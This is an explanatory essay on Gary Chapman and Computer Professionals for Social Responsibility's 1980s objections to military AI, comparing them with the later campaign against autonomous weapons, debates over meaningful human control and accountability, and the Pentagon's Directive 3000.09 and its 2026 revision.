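# Gary Chapman's 1980s critique of military AI and today's debate on autonomous weapons

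## What did Chapman and his colleagues object to in the 1980s?

Gary Chapman (1952–2010) was an American writer on technology policy and the first executive director of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an association of computer scientists that criticised the military use of computers. In the mid-1980s he and other members opposed the Pentagon's plans to build artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons and command systems. Some of those plans were steps towards autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. CPSR's members wrote about such weapons nearly thirty years before states began discussing them at the United Nations in 2014.

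Chapman came to the subject as a former soldier and a student of politics, not as a programmer. His friend Duffy recalls in *My remembrance of Gary Chapman* that he had served in the US Army Special Forces, the "Green Berets", and was studying for a doctorate in political science at Stanford when CPSR hired him. His research there already concerned the military use of AI. UT Austin's obituary, *LBJ School Faculty Member, Renowned Internet Policy Expert Gary Chapman*, says he led CPSR from 1984 to 1991, though a colleague dates the start to 1 January 1985. He later taught at the University of Texas and died on 14 December 2010.

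### CPSR and the Strategic Computing Initiative

CPSR grew out of a mailing list on which Severo Ornstein, who had worked on the military air-defence system SAGE early in his career, and other researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) began discussing nuclear war in 1981. The group chose a name in the summer of 1982 and registered as a non-profit early in 1983. It copied Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose doctors used their medical standing to contradict official talk of surviving a nuclear attack. CPSR's computer scientists planned to use their knowledge of software in the same way. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, trace the association's history from its archives and interviews with its leaders. Membership peaked at about 3,100 in 1988–89, and the association lasted until May 2013, according to Stanford Libraries' *Guide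 to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records*.

In October 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced the programme that drew CPSR into the argument over AI. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) laid out a plan for "machine intelligence technology" at a cost of roughly $600 million over five years. (The programme ran until 1993 and cost about $1 billion.) It was separate from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield, which CPSR also opposed. DARPA picked three military applications to "pull" the research along:

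- an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, in essence a tank that drives itself;
- a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, which would converse in English and help with navigation and picking targets;
- a battle management system for a Navy carrier group, which would keep track of friendly and hostile forces and advise the commander.

The military had paid for most American AI research since the late 1950s. In 1983 it began tying that research to specific products, as Beusmans and Wieckert point out in *Computing, research, and war* (1989). Beyond these three products, DARPA's planners imagined "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out attack missions over long distances.

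DARPA began its case for the programme with a story about a weakness in existing computers. In a recent conflict, one side had a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. The other side, which owned the same model, learned to defeat it by sending aircraft in groups of four that then split off in four directions. The radar jittered around the average position of the four until it had lost them all. The remedy was logically simple, but nobody in the field could program it. Engineers had to recreate the situation at home, write new software and fly it out, which took several days. DARPA concluded that the forces needed machines that could adapt to surprises on the spot.

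### The 1984 argument from reliability

Ornstein and two PARC colleagues, the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, answered in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They argued, in words Finn and DuPont quote, that "like all computer systems, artificial intelligence systems may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They held that better engineering would not remove this fundamental limit on reliability, and concluded that nobody should use such systems to make decisions in "situations of potentially devastating consequence".

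The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and the expert systems of the day show why the authors found it plausible. To build one, an engineer might watch a skilled mechanic, chart how the mechanic made decisions, and turn the chart into a program. The program contained only what the mechanic and the engineer had thought to include. This worked tolerably well for repairing cars or preparing tax returns, where the range of cases is narrow and well understood. It suits war poorly, because an enemy tries to create situations that the program's builders did not anticipate.

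DARPA would have accepted the first premise, at least for existing machines, since its own radar story is an example. But DARPA expected the new AI to cope where older software had failed, while Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought it would still be software, with its designers' assumptions somewhat harder to see. Neither side could point to a working system that settled the question.

The argument is incomplete because it does not compare the machine with the person it would replace, who also misjudges surprises. The radar story helps the critics here, since people noticed the trick and worked out the answer. But DARPA also argued that battles were moving too fast, and with too much information, for people to keep up. Its planners wrote that missile defence systems would have to react so quickly that "almost complete reliance" on automation was likely. They added that the factors bearing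 on the decision would be very complex and unpredictable, which is close to the case in which the three authors most wanted a person to decide.

### What counted as an autonomous weapon

The *Bulletin* article was about computer decisions in general, nuclear ones included. To talk about weapons, CPSR's writers needed to say how much independence a machine had. An article by Roth in *The CPSR Newsletter* arranged computerised weapons along a scale. Stanford University's *History & Development of Autonomous Weapons*, a page from a later student project, summarises its levels:

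- **Direct operator control.** A person in physical contact with the machine controls it.
- **Teleoperator control.** A person still controls it, but from a distance.
- **Preprogrammed operation.** The machine follows a fixed set of orders by itself on the battlefield.
- **Structured control.** The machine uses artificial vision or other sensors to respond, in a rudimentary way, to what is around it.

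Full autonomy goes beyond the last of these. The scale runs from more human control to less, but the usual modern definition is based on one task, choosing the target. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), for instance, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "could select and engage targets without human intervention".

Roth's scale puts a remotely piloted aircraft, for example, under teleoperator control. Its pilot watches through a camera from far away. If a column of vehicles appears, the pilot judges whether it is hostile and whether to fire. Distance has changed the danger to the pilot, but a person still picks the target.

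In the 1980s, the US Army asked industry to propose "intelligent projectiles and missiles" that would search for armoured vehicles and decide on board which one to attack. *The Divided Mind of …*, a magazine article by Beers (1987), quotes the request. A crew would launch such a missile towards an area. If its sensors registered four vehicles, the software would choose among them, and the crew would not know beforehand which it would hit, or whether one of the four was a tractor. Neither the missile nor the aircraft has anyone aboard, but only the missile is an autonomous weapon, because its software chooses the target.

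A weapon can also travel a long way unattended without meeting the definition. If a person chose the target before launch and the weapon only follows a stored route, it counts as preprogrammed. The Stanford students' definition is oddly stricter. It requires a weapon to "aim, fire, and reload all on its own", which would exclude missiles because they do not reload.

The Robotic Ranger, an experimental vehicle from the Grumman Corporation, was a harder case. Chapman kept a publicity photograph of it in his desk and showed it to Beers. The vehicle had four wheels, two barrels and a glass eye, which the caption said provided "autonomous target acquisition" and told friend from foe. Chapman took this to mean that the machine would decide who the enemy was and then fire. Grumman's representatives replied that a person at the other end of a three-kilometre optical fibre could override it. The Ranger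 would still count as autonomous on that description, because it would attack unless somebody stopped it in time. It would not count as autonomous if the person monitoring it had to approve each shot.

### Chapman's own case

Chapman stated his objections most directly in two newsletter articles, from 1986 and 1987. *Remembering Gary* (Latella, 2011), a memorial talk by an Italian computer scientist who had worked with Chapman, reproduces long passages from both. This report takes other parts of the 1987 article, including its account of the Pentagon's motives, from the Stanford student project, so the wording there is the students' unless they quote him.

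The 1986 article dealt with AirLand Battle, the Army's new doctrine of fast, flexible fighting supported by computers. Chapman compared military magazines' descriptions of it with advertisements for business computers, which promised small companies the advantages of large ones. He wrote that some people had argued that unreliable electronic sensors, and unreliable programs for reading them, contributed to the enormous tonnage of bombs the United States dropped in Vietnam. He also cited studies from the National War College, which found that routine bombing from high altitude by coordinates tended towards "over-killing". People who kill from far away, with little or no contact with their victims, call in heavy firepower more readily. He expected highly automated weapons to turn most soldiers into "either bystanders or casualties".

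Chapman also questioned whether military AI would be reliable. Brian McCune, a co-founder of the military AI contractor Advanced Decision Systems, had written that AI systems, unlike humans, were "good at handling the myriad details of complex situations". Chapman replied that this contradicted the experience of most AI researchers, who had managed to build systems only where the variables stayed within a well-understood range. General Electric was working on a battle management system to handle missing or contradictory information, and Chapman remarked that a computer that could produce useful analyses with missing information "will truly be a marvel".

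Up to this point, Chapman's article is close to what Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had said, but it ends with a different kind of objection. "There is no known way to hold a machine responsible for its actions," Chapman wrote. A machine can kill, but it cannot feel remorse or guilt, and so nobody can punish it. He compared the development of such machines to the invention of nuclear weapons and thought it probably as irreversible. His objection about responsibility would apply even if the machine worked perfectly. The obvious reply is that responsibility stays with people. According to the Stanford students, Beusmans and Wieckert argued that the officer who orders the weapon's use and the operator who decides to use it must answer for it, and that the designers must acknowledge their part. This works well when those people could foresee what the weapon would hit. It is less convincing for the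 missile over the four vehicles, because the crew knew the area and the type of target but did not choose the specific victim.

The 1987 article "Thinking About 'Autonomous' Weapons" challenged the Pentagon's reasons for wanting machines to replace soldiers. *Arguments For*, another page of Stanford University's student project, credits several of its points to Chapman. American planners could not match Soviet numbers and hoped to make up the difference with computers, a field in which they thought the Soviet Union was five to seven years or more behind. The supply of recruits was also shrinking, as the number of American males aged 15 to 19 had fallen from about 10.7 million in 1980 to about 8.6 million when Chapman wrote. The public disliked casualties, and General William Westmoreland, who had commanded US forces in Vietnam, was confident that Americans would welcome developments that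 "replace wherever possible the man with the machine".

Stanford University's *Conclusion*, from the same project, reports that Chapman put the Pentagon's spending on autonomous weapons at more than $300 million a year. That was about twice what DARPA awarded under the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1986, which was just over $140 million according to Beers. Chapman was presumably also counting the armed services' own projects.

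Chapman answered the argument about casualties by saying that the policy left soldiers "at the mercy of the reliability of complex high technology weapons systems", with less and less control over their own fate. This has some force for soldiers who fight alongside the machines, but less for those who stay behind while the machines go. The students, who were otherwise sympathetic, found the argument that the weapons would keep soldiers safer "difficult to counter". In his closing passage, Chapman wrote that if modern weapons have made war too lethal for humans to fight, people should question how nations provide for their security. He called killing a person with a machine that can feel no regret a "monstrous crime".

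By early 1987, Beers reports, Chapman also believed that the Geneva Conventions already banned such "killer robots". He had consulted experts in international law, including Telford Taylor, the former chief US prosecutor at Nuremberg. He thought the case was strong enough to take to the United Nations and the World Court, and he was planning a public campaign.

The same year, he and David Bellin published *Computers in Battle, Will They Work?* (1987). Chapman wrote only one of its eleven chapters, "The New Generation of High-Technology Weapons", so the book as a whole does not represent his views alone. Jonathan Jacky wrote the chapter on the Strategic Computing Initiative, Tom Athanasiou wrote the one on AI as military technology, and the philosopher John Ladd wrote the reflections on ends and means. Jacky (1989), in a newsgroup post on *Computer enhancements of warfare*, called the book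 "quite partisan" but "extremely thoroughly researched", and admitted that he had written part of it.

### Wrong, or unworkable?

CPSR's members had disagreed from the start about whether to tell the public that military computing was wrong or only that it was not technically feasible. Suchman often led their discussions of this question in 1982. Smith, the association's first president, strongly favoured technical arguments, above all those about the limits of computers, and his side largely won. Finn and DuPont judge that CPSR stood out among anti-war groups because it questioned the technology's reliability rather than resting its case on the ethics of the arms race.

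Focusing on software let members speak as experts and work with people who did not share their politics. David Parnas, who resigned in 1985 from an advisory panel on the missile shield because he thought its goals unattainable, did not share all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons research. The association circulated his papers anyway, and he wrote a chapter for *Computers in Battle*. The drawback was that a purely technical objection no longer holds once the technology works. The 1984 article partly avoids this problem by calling the limit fundamental and drawing a moral conclusion from it. Chapman used both technical and moral arguments. He questioned whether the weapons would work in the subtitle of his book, and he ended his newsletter articles by condemning them whether they worked or not.

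Many computer scientists were unpersuaded, and the initiative had broad support in the field, including among researchers at PARC, where Mark Stefik argued for it in 1985. Supporters saw a chance to shape computer science for generations. They could also regard the weapons as something of a pretext, since DARPA's managers had included the military applications partly to satisfy generals and justify the budget to Congress. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky, an opponent, dismisses the supporters' replies as "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections".

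The critics worried that military funding would distort AI research. In 1987 that funding was on course to exceed $170 million a year, according to congressional estimates Beers cites, while the National Science Foundation, the next largest federal source, provided about $6 million. Designers were telling Fred Weingarten, who was directing a study of the field for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, that they could get funding only for short-term military work. McCune was content with the arrangement. He told Beers that defence problems were the "hardest, most stimulating" ones available. He also described his firm's work on missile defence as help for human decision makers, who would need a computer to summarize what was happening after missiles were launched.

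DARPA defended the programme by arguing that the new systems would help the United States hold off larger conventional forces, and so make a major conflict less likely. As the Stanford students explain this reasoning, once the Soviet Union had matched the American nuclear arsenal, the threat to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons lost credibility, so the Western allies needed stronger conventional forces. On this view, refusing to automate was also risky. The 1984 argument doesn't directly answer this point, because it covers the errors a machine might make in a crisis but not whether having the machine makes the crisis less likely.

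## Does the campaign against killer robots repeat their arguments?

Since 2009, campaigners against autonomous weapons have repeated most of the objections that CPSR's members made in the 1980s, sometimes in nearly the same words. The campaigners say more about civilians and about who is responsible for an unlawful death, and less about the soldiers who would fight beside the machines. They also want a treaty, whereas CPSR mainly addressed the public and its own profession.

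### How the later movement arose

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann, and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield in September 2009. In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), they called for international talks on military robots and proposed that the talks consider, among other things, a ban on armed autonomous machines.

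Participants at a workshop in Berlin in October 2010 went further. By a majority vote, they declared it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force, and said that at least one person must be legally accountable for every such decision. The resulting Berlin Statement also called for limits on the range, payload and number of remotely piloted weapons. Some participants disagreed with the text or with the ethics behind it.

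Seven non-governmental organisations met in New York in October 2012 to set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The next month, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which asked states to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them. The organisations launched the campaign in London on 23 April 2013, a month before CPSR dissolved.

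The Campaign's launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), names nine organisations on its steering committee. Several had helped to win the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. The first spokesperson listed is Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines. ICRAC, a group of scientists and philosophers, had one of the nine seats. CPSR had been an association of computer scientists, while the Campaign's leaders mostly came from humanitarian work. This difference in background probably explains much of the difference in emphasis.

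### What meaningful human control requires

Article 36, a British organisation on the steering committee, gave the campaigners the phrase "meaningful human control" for what they wanted to preserve. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) asked for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under such control. Moyes (2016), in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, confirms that his organisation coined the phrase. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), it means control over selecting and attacking targets.

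The word "meaningful" is there to exclude a person who only goes through the motions. The British government had said that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 (2015) replied that this must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer says so. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, made the same point to diplomats in Geneva: someone who fires on a computer's cue, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. Their list of requirements begins with the equipment, which should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The usual requirements for the person are:

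- knowledge of the target and of what surrounds it;
- enough time to judge whether to attack;
- the power to stop or change the attack;
- accountability for the result.

Suppose a program proposes a building as a target, labels it a command post, and gives an operator ten seconds to approve the strike. Because a person approves each attack, this is a decision-support system, and a ban limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it. The operator can refuse, but ten seconds is only long enough to read the label, not to find out what it is based on or who else is in the building. The operator therefore has formal control but not meaningful control. If the label is wrong, a court could blame the operator, who had no way to check it.

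Real systems came close to full autonomy well before 2012. Human Rights Watch quotes the military writer P. W. Singer on the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its operators had about half a second to overrule it, and few were willing to challenge what they saw as the machine's better judgment. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. Human Rights Watch therefore classed a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was too limited to matter.

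More time does not help operators who know only what the machine shows them. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) describes a fighter pilot whose computer merges the radar data and marks each aircraft on a screen as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but depends on the marks being right. Officers relying on the missile-defence summaries that Brian McCune planned in the 1980s would have been in the same position.

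A few seconds can be enough, however, when the judgment is simple. The C-RAM shoots at shells in flight, and delay may kill the people underneath. The person who presented the first draft of the Berlin Statement also wrote *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay that ICRAC published without endorsing. The writer supports a ban but thinks any credible treaty will have to exempt such defences, provided that people supervise them continuously and switch them on only when an attack is coming.

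So no fixed number of seconds can define meaningful control, and the phrase remains vague. Moyes acknowledges that different groups use it in different ways, and Article 36's *Evaluating human control* calls it a "placeholder". Governments can therefore easily endorse the phrase without agreeing on how much control it requires.

### Surprise and speed

At the Campaign's launch, Sharkey said that using these weapons against an "adaptive enemy in unanticipated circumstances" would be a grave military error. An enemy could jam, hack or fool them. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made nearly the same argument in 1984, and also used the word "unanticipated".

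CPSR's writers had in mind the surprises of nuclear alerts and tank battles, while Human Rights Watch was thinking of surprises in wars where fighters wear no uniform and hide among civilians. In one of its examples, a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise the fear and the game, but a machine might register one person running towards it and two more with weapons. The law requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and here that depends on reading people's intentions.

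The worry about losing control also returned, along with DARPA's argument that battles were becoming too fast for people. Sparrow accepts much of this as a forecast. He expects air combat to leave less time for a decision than a person needs. The radio link to a human supervisor is also a weak point that an enemy will attack. Once one country has weapons that work without supervision, the others will have a strong incentive to follow.

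The Berlin Statement's supporters drew the opposite conclusion from DARPA's. They thought the machines themselves were speeding up war, and they rejected the claim that robots would need to decide for themselves to survive. If human control made armed robots less effective, especially against each other, the supporters would welcome that. This makes sense if both sides accept the limit, but a country that accepted it alone might lose to one that didn't.

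### Who answers for an unlawful death

An obvious reply to Chapman's objection about responsibility was that officers and designers are responsible for what the machine does. Sparrow's 2007 article is the most careful attempt to show that this reply fails.

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew that they were surrendering and had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a human pilot had done this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

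- **The programmers** may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong people. If it also learns from experience, they could not have predicted or controlled what it did. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- **The commanding officer** accepted a risk, as an officer does when ordering artillery fire that may land off target. But the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer for the choice.
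- **The machine** cannot be guilty unless people can punish it, and Sparrow thinks that punishment requires suffering. If engineers did build a machine whose suffering mattered morally, its destruction would matter too, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to be blamed themselves. He holds that a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it, and he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

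The argument is strongest for machines that nobody had built. Sparrow says that existing weapons are similar enough to artillery for the officer to remain responsible. This reasoning seems to apply to the missile the Army wanted in the 1980s, since its crew would have known it might pick the wrong vehicle.

Human Rights Watch turned the problem into a legal one that does not depend on such advanced machines. The law holds commanders liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known it was coming and failed to prevent or punish it. That would cover a commander who recklessly sends out a dangerous machine, but not one who had no reason to expect the attack. Programmers commit a war crime only if they intend the result. Families could in theory sue the manufacturer, but war victims are often poor and displaced, and they would have to bring the case in a foreign court.

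Supporters of the weapons reply that there is no new gap in responsibility, because the existing law of intent and negligence covers the people who launch an attack. They are right about careless commanders, but the hard case is a careful commander whose machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Ordinary accidents in war also go unpunished, but Sparrow treats those as regrettable exceptions. He objects to a weapon that would typically leave no one to hold responsible for its killings.

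### Dignity, civilians and the soldier

Chapman said little about why killing by machine was a "monstrous crime", but Sparrow gives a reason. He argues that the least people owe an enemy is for someone to accept responsibility for the decision to take his life. Otherwise they treat him like vermin. The dead person's relatives are also entitled to know who made the decision and why. Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that meaningful human control would protect the dignity of human life, as well as make it easier to obey the law and assign blame.

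The dignity argument covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and it would still apply to a machine that never hit the wrong target. Its weakness is that people who do not share the intuition behind it have little reason to accept it. A bomb dropped from high altitude doesn't show its victims much respect either, although a person did decide to drop it. The ICRAC essayist acknowledged this weakness, calling human control a new principle that nobody could derive from existing law, and hoped that widespread revulsion at the idea of machines deciding to kill would lead people to accept it.

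The later movement's case centres on civilians, whereas Chapman wrote at least as much about the danger to American soldiers and doubted that the technology would benefit them. Human Rights Watch assumed that robots would keep soldiers safer and called that a laudable goal, but worried that leaders who do not expect to lose their own troops may go to war more readily. Civilians in the war zone would then suffer more of the harm.

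### Might a robot obey the law better than a soldier?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case on the other side. He argued that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, because they could take in more information, process it faster, and act without fear, anger, or the need to protect themselves. For example, a robot could wait before firing at a figure in a doorway, when a frightened soldier may shoot because waiting could be fatal.

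Human Rights Watch describes the "ethical governor" that Arkin proposed for this purpose. The robot would first check whether the law or its rules of engagement prohibited the attack, for example because the target was a civilian, and whether its orders required the attack. It would then estimate the military value of the strike and the likely harm to civilians, and fire only if the value justified the harm. Arkin said it was too early to tell whether this would work.

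Human Rights Watch answered that emotions restrain soldiers as well as provoke them. If a child points a gun at a soldier, the law may allow the soldier to shoot, but he might think of his own children and look for another way. Troops sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, but a dictator with robots would not have to worry about that. Human Rights Watch also argued that no formula could weigh civilian lives against military advantage, because the judgment depends on the circumstances and requires common sense.

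The report also claimed that technology could never enable a machine to read human intentions. This 2012 prediction is a weaker basis for a permanent ban than the point about mercy. Mercy is hard to rely on too, since frightened or angry soldiers also kill people whom the law protects. Wittes (2012) objected to the ban within two weeks of the report's publication and made Arkin's comparison in his title, *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans*.

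CPSR's 1984 argument did not compare autonomous weapons with the alternatives, and the result of that comparison depends on which alternative is used. The ICRAC essayist conceded that a robot able to recognise people carrying weapons could be expected to harm fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the roof. Chapman's evidence about over-killing from high altitude supports the same point. The essayist concluded that opponents should not base their case on accuracy, because doubts about accuracy would justify regulation and a slow introduction but not a ban.

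Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for a treaty, also thinks the argument over accuracy was a mistake, but for a different reason. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he points out that a more accurate weapon protects civilians only if armies use it the same way they used the old one. If more groups use it, more often and in less clear-cut situations, more civilians may die.

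Russell expects that, because a weapon that needs no operator can be small and cheap. He estimates that a flying robot smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person with three grams of explosive. A shipping container could hold a million of them, and one person could launch them all. Chapman compared autonomous weapons to nuclear ones only in that their invention could not be reversed, but Russell thinks they could become weapons of mass destruction themselves.

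### A treaty, a code or a refusal

CPSR relied mostly on its members' professional standing. They could inform the public and decline military work. Chapman also thought of going to the United Nations and the World Court, but he meant to rely on the existing Geneva Conventions, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants new law. Its *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) proposes both prohibitions and positive duties, aimed at systems that people do not meaningfully control.

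Russell's first idea was much closer to CPSR's. When Human Rights Watch asked him to support the new campaign in February 2013, he suggested starting with a professional code for computer scientists, along the lines of "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans." Human Rights Watch had also recommended a code for roboticists, alongside its proposed treaty. A profession can adopt a code without waiting for governments, but an army could still build these weapons if it found engineers willing to do the work.

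Russell later worked for a treaty, and in July 2015 he helped launch an open letter calling for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers signed, including almost all the leaders of the field. In the 1980s, many of their predecessors had backed the Strategic Computing Initiative. But signing a letter is far easier for a researcher than turning down a grant, so comparing the two episodes gives only a rough measure of how opinion changed.

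In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons because, it said, today's models are not reliable enough. Both the refusal and the reason recall CPSR, although CPSR looked to individual scientists to decline the work. But CPSR's writers claimed that the limit was fundamental, while an objection to today's models may disappear as the models improve. The Pentagon can also still go to another company.

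### Influence or resemblance?

None of the movement's founding documents (ICRAC's *Mission Statement*, the Berlin Statement, *Losing Humanity* and the Campaign's launch statement) cites Chapman or CPSR, and neither does Sparrow's article. The Campaign described *Losing Humanity* as the first in-depth report on the subject by a non-governmental organisation. Chapman used the phrase "killer robots" in 1987, but this does not show that the later campaigners took the name from him.

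Human Rights Watch did quote one warning from Chapman's time. In a 1987 legal commentary, the International Committee of the Red Cross wrote that remote weapons and sensors were automating the battlefield and leaving the soldier "an increasingly less important role". Chapman had made much the same prediction a year earlier. People outside CPSR evidently had similar worries, so a later writer could have come across them without reading its newsletter.

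Lucy Suchman, who co-wrote the 1984 article with two others, was also one of 21 people who endorsed the Berlin Statement by name in October 2010, by then at Lancaster University in England. CPSR had mostly chosen the technical argument, but the Berlin Statement gave first place to the moral argument that machines should not decide to use force against people, however well they work.

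## How have governments answered these concerns?

Governments have not agreed on a treaty. In 2012 the United States adopted an internal policy that permits autonomous weapons but requires the Pentagon to test all of them and submit most to senior officials for approval. Other states have discussed the subject at the United Nations since 2014. By November 2026 they had agreed on a good deal of text, but not on whether any of it should be binding.

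### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, the same month Human Rights Watch first called for a ban. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a revised version in January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

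The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone has activated it, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator can override also count, so Grumman's Robotic Ranger would have qualified even with a person connected to it by optical fibre.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a group, but a model of tank is too general. The missile that the Army wanted in the 1980s would be semi-autonomous if the crew had picked out one column of vehicles, even though its software would choose which vehicle to hit, but autonomous if the crew knew only that enemy armour was probably in the area. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions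 Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

Designers of both kinds of weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define the phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision repeated the 2012 wording without clarifying it. One argument for leaving the phrase undefined is that shooting down rockets requires less deliberation than striking a house. But without a definition, it is hard to show that anyone has broken the standard.

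The standard does not require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, made this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) because officials and commentators often cite a requirement for a "human in the loop" that does not exist. Operators and commanders can exercise judgment while planning the mission. An officer who sends a drone to destroy air-defence radars in one valley during the next hour has made a judgment about using force, even if nobody sees the radars before the drone hits them. Advocates of meaningful human control would ask how much the officer knew about the valley.

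The directive also doesn't prohibit any class of weapon. Instead, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary in charge of research joins them for the first, and the under secretary in charge of acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

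Several kinds of weapon do not need this approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles, including uncrewed ones, by attacking equipment rather than people;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary can also waive the review, but not the testing rules, in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines.

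The first exemption matters most for decision-support systems. The directive calls for displays that trained operators can readily understand, but it sets no minimum time for a decision, so a weapon whose operator has ten seconds to approve each target is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Software that recommends targets but is not part of a weapon may not be covered by the directive at all. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

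Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is. Pentagon officials would not say whether any weapons had gone through it, although a reporter asked them for months in 2023 (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

### Can testing deal with surprise?

The Pentagon accepts Ornstein, Smith and Suchman's 1984 premise that computers can fail in situations nobody anticipated. Its definition of "failure" includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", alongside jamming, decoys and coding errors. But it treats such failures as a risk to reduce, while the three authors saw them as a reason to keep computers out of the gravest decisions.

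Under the directive, testers must show that a weapon will "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". They must also look for behaviour its designers did not expect. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or request more input from the operator. Once it is in service, the armed forces must watch for changes in its surroundings that call for further tests. Engineers must also be able to reprogram it quickly, which addresses the problem in DARPA's radar story, where the fix took several days to reach the field.

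The limits on time and area give the Pentagon its best reply to the critics, because they contain the damage even from an error that nobody foresaw. Suppose a drone is allowed to hunt for missile launchers within a ten-kilometre square for thirty minutes. If the enemy has parked lorries there that look like launchers, the drone may destroy the lorries, but it will not attack others in the neighbouring province the next day. Engineers can then correct the fault in every copy of the drone. The Pentagon could add that nobody can test a soldier, or an ordinary guided missile, in every situation either.

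A defender of the 1984 position would answer that testers can stage only the surprises they think of, and an enemy will look for others. Because every copy of a weapon runs the same software, one trick may fool them all before anyone can correct it. Engineers reprogram the weapon only after its first mistake, and the limits on time and area do not protect the lorry drivers.

The critics are right that tests cannot cover unforeseen events, but this does not establish how often such events will happen or how much harm they will do. Experience can provide a fair estimate for a gun that shoots down rockets every week. It is a much weaker guide to the first days of a war between major powers, when both sides would use methods they had kept hidden.

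How much risk is tolerable is also in dispute. The Pentagon says it aims to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive gives no figure and leaves the thresholds to one of the department's under secretaries. It calls for stricter testing where a mistake would do more harm. But the 1984 authors thought that no amount of testing would be enough in some situations, and the directive does not recognise any such situations.

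### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. In his order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the military's adoption of AI. The order requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, but defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which does not require a person to approve attacks. It also tells agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on. That would leave companies less room for refusals like Anthropic's in February.

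A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or restricted commanders' use of judgment. Chapman had similarly worried about soldiers who depended on unreliable machines. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved its own rules.

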